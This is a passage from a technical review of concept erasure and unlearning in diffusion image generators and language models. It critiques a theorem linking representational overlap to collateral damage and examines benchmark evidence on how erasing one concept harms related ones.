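Erasing a yes-or-no concept requires losing at most one bit of information, but erasing "dog" from an image generator can still ruin many pictures because mutual information doesn't measure resemblance. Simai and colleagues note that any reversible relabelling of Z leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same fixed order loses no information but makes every picture unrecognisable.

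Conversely, a large loss of information can be almost invisible. An uncompressed colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Dropping the last binary digit of each would remove up to 786,432 bits but hardly change how the picture looks.

Saillenfest points out that infinitely many maps satisfy both of MUtE's conditions, including ones that distort the vectors arbitrarily. MUtE therefore favours maps that mostly shift each group as a whole. On a set of word vectors, similarities between vectors agreed with human ratings about as well after erasure (a correlation of 0.71) as before (0.70). But each word kept only 19% of its nearest neighbours, although this was more than with FaRM (13%) or KRaM (10%).

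Perfect erasure, like SCORE's goal, requires independence from the concept rather than its absence. In the eight-item example, one could achieve this and keep the maximum of 2 bits by leaving the four dogs alone and turning each kitchen into a different dog. If dogs appear in 20% of a generator's images from unrelated prompts, H(A) is only 0.722 bits, but by the q − r bound, removing every dog must change at least a fifth of the images.

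The distance that erasure moves the vectors would reflect visible damage more closely than information loss does. Suppose two equally common groups of vectors have averages a distance d apart. Perfect erasure gives both groups the same average, so the average squared change to the vectors must be at least d²/4. This lower bound grows with d, while the minimum information loss for disjoint groups stays at one bit.

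But even a limit on distance wouldn't explain why erasing horses also damages donkeys. The transformations in these proofs can treat each vector separately, so they could move the vectors for horses and leave the ones for donkeys unchanged. An edit to a generator's weights, however, affects every vector that passes through those weights.

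## How does overlap inside the model limit erasure?

Wang and colleagues, who ran the "horse" tests in the first section, state a theorem about how an edit can spread from one concept to another. According to the theorem, if a target concept shares part of the model's internal space with other concepts, any thorough erasure must disturb those concepts in proportion to the overlap. The proof has a gap that matters most for concepts like donkeys. A weaker result does follow from the same assumptions, but it depends on how often the target appears without being requested, not on the overlap.

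### The region a concept occupies

Take one cross-attention layer of the denoising network at one denoising step. For a prompt p, average the layer's output over all locations in the image. This gives a single vector Φ(p), the prompt's activation. The target's activation region R is the set of activations of all prompts whose images show the target:

R = {Φ(p) : the image generated from p shows c}

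An ideal detector decides what each image shows. Separate points have no volume, so the definition thickens the region. Let R⁺ contain every point within a distance ρ of R, and let U be the union of the thickened regions of all other concepts. The overlap coefficient is

κ = vol(R⁺ ∩ U) / vol(R⁺)

It is 0 if no other concept enters the target's thickened region and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

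*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) anticipated this idea by scoring how entangled the training examples to forget are with the examples to keep. Every unlearning algorithm it tested did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones.

### The theorem

Robust erasure again means that no prompt produces the target with a probability above the residual rate r. Let Φ′(p) be the activation after erasure. The preservation error γ is an upper limit on the average shift for prompts about other concepts:

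average of ‖Φ′(p) − Φ(p)‖ < γ

The average gives every other concept the same weight, whether or not it resembles the target.

The theorem has two stated assumptions:

- Smoothness: if two prompts differ in their probability of producing the target, the difference is at most L times the distance between their activations. The same holds between the original and erased models.
- Minimum displacement: robust erasure moves every activation in R by at least some distance Δ > 0.

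The conclusion is that the average shift is at least κΔ, and that

γ ≥ κ(1 − r) / L

It follows that if κ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure (r = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0).

To estimate L, the researchers changed prompts for ten concepts in four ways, from swapping in a synonym to naming an unrelated concept. For each pair of prompts, they divided the change in a classifier's probability for the original concept by the distance between activations. No ratio exceeded 0.174. For "horse", using this value for L, their estimate of κ = 0.81, and r = 5%, the theorem gives an average shift of at least 4.4.

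Finding no violations weakly supports smoothness, because any finite set of pairs with distinct activations satisfies the condition for some L. The experiment also compared prompts only within the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the erased one.

### The proof

1. A prompt in the target's region produced the target with probability 1 before erasure and produces it with probability at most r afterwards. By smoothness, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − r)/L.
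2. Some prompts about other concepts have activations in the overlap, within ρ of the target's region. These activations must also move by at least that distance, "by continuity of the displacement field".
3. The share of non-target prompts in the overlap is at least κ. This third assumption, called mass-volume regularity, appears only in the appendix.
4. Multiplying the share by the distance gives an average shift of at least κ(1 − r)/L.

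The first step already gives a minimum displacement, so the final formula doesn't need the second stated assumption. But the first step is wrong for prompts that produce the target only sometimes. A prompt that produces a horse in one image out of ten counts as part of the horse region, although the probability of a horse has to fall by only 0.1.

### Nearby activations need not move together

The second step is a more serious problem. Continuity means that very close activations move by similar amounts, but the movement can still shrink to zero within a distance ρ.

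As an invented counterexample, suppose each activation is a single number and there are only two prompts. "Horse" has activation 0 and always produces a horse, while "donkey" has activation 1 and always produces a donkey. Let L = 1 and ρ = 2. The thickened horse region runs from −2 to 2 and the thickened donkey region from −1 to 3, so the donkey region covers three quarters of the horse region and κ = 0.75.

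An edit moves the activation of "horse" from 0 to 1, so that this prompt also produces donkeys, and leaves "donkey" unchanged. No prompt produces a horse any more, so r = 0. Smoothness, minimum displacement and the regularity assumption all hold. The shift could even decline smoothly from 1 at activation 0 to 0 at activation 1. The theorem requires an average shift of at least 0.75 for non-target prompts, but the activation of "donkey" hasn't shifted.

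The same gap appears for any L. If a prompt's activation is a distance d from that of a prompt that always produces horses, smoothness implies that it produces horses with probability at least 1 − Ld. Robust erasure must therefore move it by at least

(1 − r)/L − d

A prompt that never produces a horse must be at least 1/L away, and at that distance the formula no longer requires any shift. The assumptions therefore guarantee a shift only for prompts that sometimes produce horses, which excludes the typical donkey prompt.

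Some existing methods don't move activations continuously. In *DSS*, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one that reads cross-attention in the middle of the network, where Wang's team also measures activations. It corrects the generation only if a score for the target exceeds a fixed threshold, so when two prompts have almost the same score, it may correct the generation for only one of them.

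### A few neighbours among many concepts

The third step mistakenly uses a share of the target's region as a share of the prompts about other concepts. Suppose only three of 100 other concepts overlap with the horse region, and each covers a different 30% of it. Then κ = 0.9. Even if every prompt for those three concepts fell in the overlap, they would make up only 3% of non-target prompts. The overlap would then guarantee an average shift of 0.03Δ, not 0.9Δ.

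The regularity assumption excludes this case by requiring at least 90% of non-target prompts to be in the overlap. Wang and colleagues justify this requirement by assuming that each concept's activations are spread evenly over its region. But if the regions have equal volumes, an even spread puts 30% of each neighbour's prompts in the overlap, which together make up 0.9% of all non-target prompts.

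The researchers' own list of 65 concepts has the same problem. Only seven of the other 64 count as neighbours of "horse", and they report negligible overlap with the rest. At most 11% of non-target prompts can therefore be in the overlap, but the assumption requires 81%.

In their measurements, erasing "horse" with STEREO moved activations for pony, donkey and deer prompts by about 9.0 on average, and those for castle and car prompts by 2.1. If three of 100 concepts moved by 9.0 and the rest by 2.1, the average would be 2.3. That is below the theorem's minimum of 4.3, calculated using L = 0.174 and the 7.5% of indirect prompts that still produced horses. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, because a larger L could remove the conflict. But about 2.0 of the 2.3 comes from the 97 unrelated concepts, whose movement has little to do with overlap.

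### Erasing without moving the activations

A filter on finished images can erase a concept without changing any activation. For example, Stable Diffusion v1.4 includes a safety checker that turns explicit images black (*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). A perfect checker for horses would achieve r = 0 and γ = 0 for any κ. It would violate smoothness, because no finite L allows the probability of a horse to fall from 1 to 0 while the activation stays the same.

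Wang and colleagues describe the theorem as covering any unlearning mechanism that moves the target's activations. Filters don't move them, so the theorem doesn't measure the fidelity lost when a filter blacks out racetrack pictures that happen to contain horses.

Smoothness can also fail for methods that act inside the model. The image depends on more than the one layer, because other connections carry information past it to later layers. The researchers acknowledge this and treat L as a constant for the whole network that accounts for these other influences. But if two prompts have the same activation and different chances of producing a horse, no value of L is large enough. If no such prompts exist, any prompt with the same activation as a horse prompt must be equally likely to produce a horse.

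A result for SEOT, a method that alters the text vectors, is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. SEOT kept horses out of 81.5% of images from direct prompts, but the researchers found that it caused no measurable shift on neighbour prompts at a later layer, where they estimated κ for "horse" at 0.61.

Even a correct lower bound on γ would not be a lower bound on damage. Smoothness limits how much an image can change for a given shift in activation, but doesn't guarantee any change. Later layers might cancel the shift, so a donkey prompt whose activation moved by 9.0 could still produce a perfect donkey.

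### The bound that survives

Smoothness does give a lower bound on γ that avoids regions and volumes. If the original model shows the target with probability g(p) for some non-target prompt, robust erasure must reduce this to at most r. The prompt's activation must therefore move by at least (g(p) − r)/L. Averaging over all non-target prompts gives

γ ≥ (q − r) / L

where q is the spontaneous rate on those prompts. This is the earlier bound on total variation distance, q − r, converted into units of activation. If horses appeared in 20% of images for other concepts, perfect erasure with L = 0.174 would shift activations by at least 1.1 on average. For donkey prompts that never produce horses, the minimum is again zero.

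The general idea that shared structure leads to collateral damage has better support than the theorem. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests three methods of removing biology knowledge on six language models, which were trained on the same Wikipedia text but differ in how strongly they separate biology from other knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separation lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two methods and 1.3 times less under the third. Because the data and methods were the same for every model, this is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, at least in language models.

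*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows how forgetting one example can worsen predictions for others in linear regression. Gradient ascent on a forgotten example x_f changes the weights along the direction of x_f. This changes the prediction for a retained example x_k in proportion to the inner product ⟨x_k, x_f⟩, and to leading order the extra loss is proportional to the square of that inner product. If all the vectors have length 1, a retained example whose inner product with x_f is 0.9 has 81 times as much extra loss as one whose inner product is 0.1. This result is specific to gradient ascent. A different change to the weights could alter the prediction for x_f without changing the prediction for x_k, unless the two vectors point along the same line.

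Overlap might therefore predict the damage from common erasure methods even though it doesn't set a minimum for all of them.

### Estimating κ

Nobody can calculate the volume of these regions directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They write 50 prompts for each concept, using the same templates and changing only the concept's name. For each prompt, they record the activation at a middle layer of the network at step 25 of 50. They compare activations by cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

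To find neighbours, they take ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls, and average each concept's activations. A candidate counts as a neighbour if the distance between its average and the target's is below the 25th percentile of all the distances between averages in that group. The estimate, κ̂, is the share of the target's activations that have at least one activation from a neighbour within a radius ρ, which is set to the median distance between the target's own activations.

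| Target | Neighbours found | κ̂, step 10 | κ̂, step 25 | κ̂, step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Cat | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Horse | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

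All five neighbours of "dog" are kinds of dog. The fox, coyote, jackal, dingo and hyena were also candidates, but none was close enough to count as a neighbour. The highest estimate in the table therefore reflects overlap between dogs and kinds of dog, which a successful erasure of "dog" should also remove. "Sunglasses" scores even higher, at 0.99, and its neighbours include "shades" and "spectacles". For "horse", mares cover 78% of the target's activations and donkeys cover 41%. Donkeys, zebras and mules together must cover between 41% and 81%.

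The denoising step matters a great deal for "castle", which scores only slightly below "cat" at step 10, but by step 25 the gap is 0.50. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that removing the text from cross-attention after the first ten steps leaves the final image of Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged. This suggests that the early estimates may be more relevant to the final image.

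However, the prompt can still affect the image later in generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) added concepts to the prompt partway through generation and checked whether they appeared in the image. Style and weather had to be added early, but in Stable Diffusion 2.1, accessories added just after the midpoint still appeared about half the time. *CAST* (2026) found that in three newer models, the similarity between the predicted image and the prompt levels off within roughly the first fifth of generation, so a midpoint measurement would be late for those models.

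The ranking of the five targets is more stable than their values. At five other layers, the ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the one at the chosen layer, although the value for "castle" ranged from 0.00 to 0.39. In SDXL, a larger model, "castle" scores 0.72.

Some of the reported numbers don't fit the described procedure. With 50 activations per target, κ̂ should be a multiple of 0.02, so values such as 0.27 and 0.89 must involve more samples or some averaging. The researchers also report that κ̂ for "castle" stays at 0.27 when a stricter threshold leaves only one neighbour, even though they say no single neighbour covers more than 12% of the castle activations. Even without these problems, 50 independent samples would give a standard error of about 0.06 for "horse", so the order of cat, horse and bear is uncertain.

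### Sample coverage is not volume

Wang and colleagues call κ̂ a lower bound on κ because it leaves out any overlap with concepts that aren't neighbours. But κ̂ is a share of samples, which can be much larger than the share of volume that κ measures. Suppose "horse" and "donkey" each have one activation, and the two are ρ/2 apart. The donkey's activation covers the horse's, so κ̂ = 1. The thickened regions are balls of radius ρ, and in this layer's 1,280 dimensions they share less than 10⁻¹⁷ of their volume. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so even a small offset nearly eliminates the overlap.

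Related estimators have similar trouble. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) studies an estimator of how much of one distribution lies near samples from another. It proves that, with realistic numbers of samples in high dimensions, any distribution inside a sphere appears to overlap completely with samples from the sphere's surface, while one just outside appears not to overlap at all. This estimator sets its radius differently from κ̂, so the result doesn't carry over directly. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) bounds the error of another overlap estimator, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

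We should therefore treat κ̂ as a measure of how close activations are, not as an estimate of the volume in the theorem. It could still help predict damage.

### How κ differs from E(c)

The visibility-based version of E(c), the information entanglement from *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, depends only on the spontaneous rate q, which anyone can estimate from images. Estimating κ requires access to the model's internal activations, and κ̂ can be high even if the target never appears unrequested. For example, if a model represented two bird species almost identically but always drew the one in the prompt, q would be zero and κ̂ close to 1.

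For ten targets, Wang and colleagues report both κ̂ and the share of the unedited model's images from indirect prompts that show the target. This share is higher than q would be, because indirect prompts suggest the target.

| Target | κ̂ | Images from indirect prompts that show the target |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 9.5% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 6.0% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 11.0% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 61.8% |
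| Butterfly | 0.66 | 12.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 96.0% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 75.5% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 85.5% |
| Car | 0.83 | 60.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 27.0% |

The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.61 across all ten targets, but only 0.10 across the five in the earlier table. Dogs have the highest overlap and appear in about a quarter of their indirect images, while cats have less overlap and appear in nearly all of theirs. Butterflies and trees have almost the same overlap, but trees appear five times as often.

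A concept can also have a high q and a low κ, because q counts prompts and κ measures volume. Suppose a fifth of all unrelated prompts are slight variations on "a day at the races" and always produce horses. Horses then appear in at least 20% of images, but these prompts have nearly identical activations and may occupy only a tiny part of the horse region. The estimate κ̂ would miss these prompts because it compares "horse" only with named candidates, which include donkeys and mares but not "racetrack".

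## Does measured damage rise with entanglement?

If shared structure causes collateral damage, erasing a concept with a high overlap estimate κ̂ should harm its neighbours more than erasing one with a low estimate. Results for image models tend to fit this prediction, but they cover few targets, and the neighbours they list include many kinds of the target itself, such as beagles for "dog". A controlled experiment on language models gives better evidence that entanglement causes damage.

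### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase horse, dog, cat, bear and castle from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one target at a time. The test used 100 images from direct prompts, 100 to 235 from indirect prompts, 50 for each of ten candidate neighbours and 50 for each of three controls, though they describe it as using about 200 images per family of prompts.

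The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over the five targets. STEREO, UCE and SEOT appeared in earlier sections. TRUST fine-tunes only the neurons most closely associated with the target.

| Method | Direct prompts: target absent | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 98.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
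| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |

(The paper's own summary gives STEREO an erasure score of 99.8%, but its results for the five targets average 98.5%.)

On average, no method exceeded both 90% erasure and 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST came closest. UCE and SEOT kept more of the neighbours but left the target in almost a fifth of the images from direct prompts. SEOT also left it in 24.5% of the images from indirect prompts, compared with 3.5% for STEREO.

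Some individual targets are exceptions to the averages. For "castle", SEOT scored 98.0% on erasure and 98.2% on neighbour preservation. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back, scored 100% and 83.1%. TRUST must also have passed both thresholds for at least one target, though the paper doesn't identify which. Its erasure scores average 94.2% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so all five must exceed 90%. Its preservation scores average 76.4% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so at least one must exceed 80%.

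Wang and colleagues conclude that only targets with low overlap allow clean erasure, because no method passed both thresholds for a target with κ̂ of 0.52 or more. But they publish per-target results for only seven of the thirteen methods, and the thresholds are arbitrary. For "fish", where κ̂ is 0.52, ESD scored 94.5% and 79.2%, so it missed by less than one point.

### Damage and overlap across ten targets

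The trend is clearest for STEREO, whose neighbour preservation falls from 31.96% for castle, the target with the lowest κ̂, to 1.81% for dog, the target with the highest. The table compares STEREO with two other methods and gives the number of each target's neighbours that are kinds of the target in ordinary usage. Ponies count as horses and pandas as bears, but tigers do not count as cats, nor koalas as bears.

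| Target | κ̂ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% |

For both STEREO and AdvUnlearn, preservation falls with each increase in κ̂. If preservation were unrelated to κ̂, a given method would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing this order. The relationship is much weaker for the other methods with results for all five targets. Their rank correlations between κ̂ and preservation are −0.5 for SalUn and SEOT, −0.3 for EDiff and 0.1 for ESD, which preserved the neighbours of "dog" best of all.

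The third column could also explain the trend, because it ranks the five targets in the same order as κ̂. A perfect method, one that removes every kind of the target and leaves everything else untouched, would score 100% for castle, 80% for cat, 43% for horse, 20% for bear and 0% for dog. Its scores would fall steadily as κ̂ rose, even though it did no collateral damage.

STEREO's 1.81% for dog may therefore be mostly successful erasure, and the list of neighbours includes nothing that could reveal damage to foxes or wolves. ESD's 93.5% means the model still drew labradors and beagles on request, which someone who wanted dogs removed would call leakage. The damage is less ambiguous for castle and cat, where STEREO scored far below the perfect method, but these are the two targets with the lowest overlap.

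The erasure method can also matter more than the target. SAeUron, which switches off selected internal features while the model generates an image, erased dogs about as well as ESD did (78% against 75%), but it preserved 4.3% of their neighbours, 89 percentage points less than ESD.

To fill the gap in κ̂ between castle and the animals, the researchers added five targets and tested them with STEREO, ESD, EDiff and SalUn. Averaged over these four methods, neighbour preservation was:

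| Target | κ̂ | Average preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | 0.37 | 65.0% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 62.0% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 61.7% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 61.3% |
| Car | 0.83 | 58.8% |

The order again matches the prediction, but the range is only about six points, and less than one point separates the middle three. Nearly all the neighbours of these targets are kinds of the target, such as cobras for "snake" and salmon for "fish". The third column of the earlier table would therefore hardly vary here, and the effect of κ̂ is much smaller. Wang and colleagues count ESD's result for "snake" as clean, with 97.9% erasure and 81.3% preservation. Given the neighbour lists, this result means that the model stopped drawing snakes for prompts that said "snake" but mostly kept its ability to draw cobras and pythons.

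The methods also didn't erase the added targets equally well. ESD removed trees from only 40% of direct images and EDiff from 32%, so their good preservation may partly reflect weak erasure. Some scores for these targets are hard to reconcile. After SalUn erased "butterfly", the classifier recognised the intended concept in about six (0.9%) of the 650 neighbour and control images, yet the reported preservation of controls is 93.9%. Both figures can be correct only if the unedited model drew at least one control correctly in at most six of its 50 images, even though the controls were things like cacti and police cars.

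The ten targets together still support a connection. Averaged over the same four methods, preservation has a rank correlation of −0.83 with κ̂, or −0.77 without castle. For individual methods, the correlation over all ten targets is −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EDiff and −0.15 for ESD. So κ̂ predicts low neighbour scores fairly well for the most aggressive method and hardly at all for the gentlest. The published scores don't separate damage from the removal of things that count as the target, though separate scores for donkeys and mares would help. None of the ten targets is an artistic style, a person or a type of harmful content, so the results may not extend to the targets that developers most often want to remove.

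### Do activation shifts confirm the theorem?

The theorem from the last section is about activation shifts, so the researchers also measured how far each edit moved the activations of neighbour prompts. With STEREO, the average shift was 75.9 when the target was castle, 234.2 for cat, 233.4 for horse, 240.9 for bear and 257.0 for dog. Across the five targets, the rank correlation between κ̂ and the shift was 0.90 for STEREO, 1.00 for ESD, 0.70 for both AdvUnlearn and EDiff, and 0.10 for SalUn.

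They then solved the theorem's formula for the smoothness constant L, as if STEREO caused exactly the minimum shift:

L = κ̂ · (1 − r) / shift

STEREO's average leakage on indirect prompts is r = 3.5%, which gives an L between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that STEREO operates at the theorem's limit.

But this calculation can't test the limit, because L was chosen to fit the shifts. It shows only that STEREO's shifts are roughly proportional to κ̂, and that result depends mostly on comparing castle with the four animals. The animals have similar κ̂ and similar shifts, both about three times castle's.

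The consistency also disappears if both quantities come from the same layer. Wang and colleagues measured the shifts at a later layer than the one they used for κ̂, but they also report κ̂ at that later layer: 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these values, L ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

The researchers also measured L independently in the experiment with altered prompts and got 0.174, about fifty times the inferred value. They attribute the difference to the model being smoother near the erased concept than elsewhere, but the two values also use different units. The measured L uses activations averaged over all locations in the image, while the inferred L uses the activations of all locations joined into one long vector. If a layer has 256 locations and an edit moves them all equally, the long vector shifts 16 times as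 far as the average. The two values are therefore not directly comparable, and neither confirms the other.

A larger shift also doesn't reliably mean more damage:

| Target and method | Average shift of neighbours | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, ESD | 235.4 | 93.5% |
| Dog, STEREO | 257.0 | 1.8% |
| Castle, ESD | 128.4 | 83.0% |
| Castle, STEREO | 75.9 | 32.0% |

For dog, two nearly equal shifts had opposite effects. For castle, the smaller shift did more harm. The direction of a shift presumably matters as well as its size, but the theorem does not account for direction.

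### Newer image models

On SDXL, which has the same kind of cross-attention, the researchers tested only ESD, on three targets. Neighbour preservation fell as κ̂ rose, from 90.9% for cat (κ̂ = 0.65) to 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92), but three targets would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Stronger erasure doesn't explain the trend, because ESD erased dogs less thoroughly than cats (77% against 99%). However, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, ESD preserved the neighbours of "dog" better than those of any other target.

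When ESD erased dog, cat or castle from FLUX, it preserved only 35.6% to 40.5% of neighbours but 95.3% to 98.9% of controls, so the damage fell mostly on neighbours. Whether the damage rises with overlap is unknown, because FLUX processes text and image together and has no layer equivalent to the one used for κ̂. The researchers tried a substitute, but it gave an overlap of 0.99 even between aeroplane and teapot.

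The FLUX results suggest that the overlap need not come from the text encoder. FLUX's T5 encoder gave κ̂ = 0 for all five original targets, while SDXL's CLIP encoders gave 1.0 for nine of ten concepts. The image models can be compared only roughly, because ESD trained different weights with different settings in each.

### Damage to related and unrelated concepts

EraseBench, which Amara and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025, covers more ways for concepts to be related. A language model proposed related concepts, and people checked that image models could draw them. Each of the more than 100 concepts has over ten prompts, and the researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion. The benchmark includes four kinds of relation:

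- Visually similar objects, such as cats and tigers.
- Artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne.
- "Subset-superset" relations, although most of these are really two members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies or lemons and limes.
- Binomial pairs, which people often mention together, such as lock and key or sun and moon.

The researchers tested ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which adds small trained layers after the cross-attention layers. For three of these methods, the table shows how often a CLIP classifier recognised the related concept.

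| Relation to the erased concept | Unedited model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visually similar objects | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Artists with similar styles | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| "Subset-superset" | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Binomial pairs | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

Erasing a concept damaged related concepts in all four kinds of relation, including the binomial pairs, some of which name things that look nothing alike. After the methods erased "lock", for example, accuracy on keys fell from 98% to between 30% and 83%. Damage therefore doesn't spread only through resemblance, though a classifier score can't show whether the cause is a shared setting, the words' frequent appearance together in captions or something else.

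Unrelated concepts showed much less damage. The classifier still recognised every image of the two controls, houses and hot-air balloons, after any of the five methods erased cats, goats or seals. This is good evidence that the damage is selective, but both controls are very easy to recognise, so the classifier may have missed subtler damage.

Classifier accuracy did not reflect some of the damage to related concepts. After erasure with UCE, accuracy on visually similar objects was only 2.3 points below the unedited model's. But when Amara and colleagues showed eleven people 50 pairs of images of concepts the erasure was meant to preserve, the participants judged the unedited model's images better and less distorted than UCE's.

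EraseBench doesn't measure how entangled each pair of concepts is, so it can't show whether damage rises steadily with entanglement. Its detailed results also suggest that no single number for a pair could predict the damage from every method. When UCE erased "goat", accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while accuracy on ibexes fell only from 46% to 40%. When AdvUnlearn erased it, accuracy on sheep was still 95%, but accuracy on ibexes fell to 14%.

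The researchers also tried protecting related concepts during erasure. Adding tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve during training improved images of both animals, but as the list grew, the model gradually began generating the erased cats again.

### A score for entangled training data

Another way to test the idea is to vary how entangled the material is before erasing it. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* did this for image classifiers, where unlearning means making a network forget particular training images. It introduced an entanglement score for unlearning, adapted from an earlier measure of learned representations.

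Let S be the images to forget, R the images to retain, and φ the network's representation of an image just before its final layer. Write μ_S and μ_R for the average representation in each set, and μ for the average over all the images. The score is

ES = [average of ‖φ − μ_R‖² over R + average of ‖φ − μ_S‖² over S] / {½ · [‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²]}

The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart the sets are. For example, suppose each representation is one number and both sets have the same size and a variance of 1. The score is 2 if their averages are 2 apart, and 200 if their averages are 0.2 apart.

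The score uses only averages and variances, so it is infinite for two sets with the same average, even if they are easy to tell apart.

The researchers chose sets of 3,000 images to forget, with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then compared each unlearned network with one retrained without the forgotten images. If g is the gap in accuracy between the two networks on a given set of images, the result is

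(1 − g on forgotten images) × (1 − g on retained images) × (1 − g on test images)

so a perfect match scores 1. Every algorithm did worse with high entanglement, especially those that teach the network wrong labels for the forgotten images, such as SalUn. The paper suggests that the wrong label also spreads to retained images with similar representations.

However, the sets of forgotten images differed in more than their entanglement. To create them, the researchers sorted the images by distance from the overall average and took different parts of the list, so some sets contained more typical images than others. The same paper reports that memorised images, which tend to be unusual, are harder for most algorithms to forget. A cleaner test would keep the data the same and change only the model.

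### Changing the model and keeping the data fixed

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* describes such a test on six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same Wikipedia text. About 3.7% of that text was about biology, the knowledge to be removed.

To separate biology from the rest, the researchers reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward network. Special training steps then treated the articles in three ways:

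- Biology articles changed only the reserved part.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the reserved part was off, so the model learned to handle them without it.
- The remaining articles changed the whole model as usual.

The six models used these special steps for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

The researchers checked the separation by comparing the models' internal representations of biology articles and other articles. They used the entanglement score and two other measures of the distance between distributions, which can distinguish sets with the same average. By all three measures, biology became more separate as the share of special steps grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Two control groups of articles that the training had not tried to separate also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

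They then removed biology from every model with three standard methods. WGA raises the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, on biology text while keeping it low on other text. WDR pushes the weights away from their original values while training on other text. RMU pushes the internal activations for biology text in random directions and holds those for other text in place. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured how much the loss on retained text had risen by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

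| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models, compared with the most entangled | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | Clear difference between the less and more separated models |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | Very small costs in all models, and the 20% model is out of order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | Error ranges overlap |

The models also had to keep their knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which overlap with biology and so resemble neighbour concepts. None of the methods trained on text from these fields. With WGA, the most separated models again lost only about a quarter as much. The order was the same with WDR, though the error ranges overlapped, and RMU showed no clear order.

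Because only the models differed, this is the best available evidence that entanglement causes damage, but the researchers acknowledge that their special training may have altered properties other than entanglement. The training concentrated biology in a few known places, so unlearning may have been easier partly because fewer weights needed to change, not only because biology shared less structure with other subjects.

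The experiment also provides little evidence about the shape of the relationship. Each level had only one model, since the five random seeds varied the unlearning and not the original training. The models also fell into two groups, those with up to 40% special steps and those with at least 60%, so the main result is close to a comparison between the two. The difference between factors of 4 and 1.3 means that even a large change in entanglement may matter little for some methods.

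### When the relationship changes sign

Entanglement can also affect how well a model forgets the target itself. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with four language models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models forget the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators, then measured how much the models still recalled, which is closer to leakage than to collateral damage.

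Their measure of entanglement applies to a prompt. They drew a network of names, linking those that appear together in the source text, and chose a few central ones. Each name n in the prompt then adds

(number of times n appears in the prompt) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central name)

Prompts that mention many prominent names therefore score highest.

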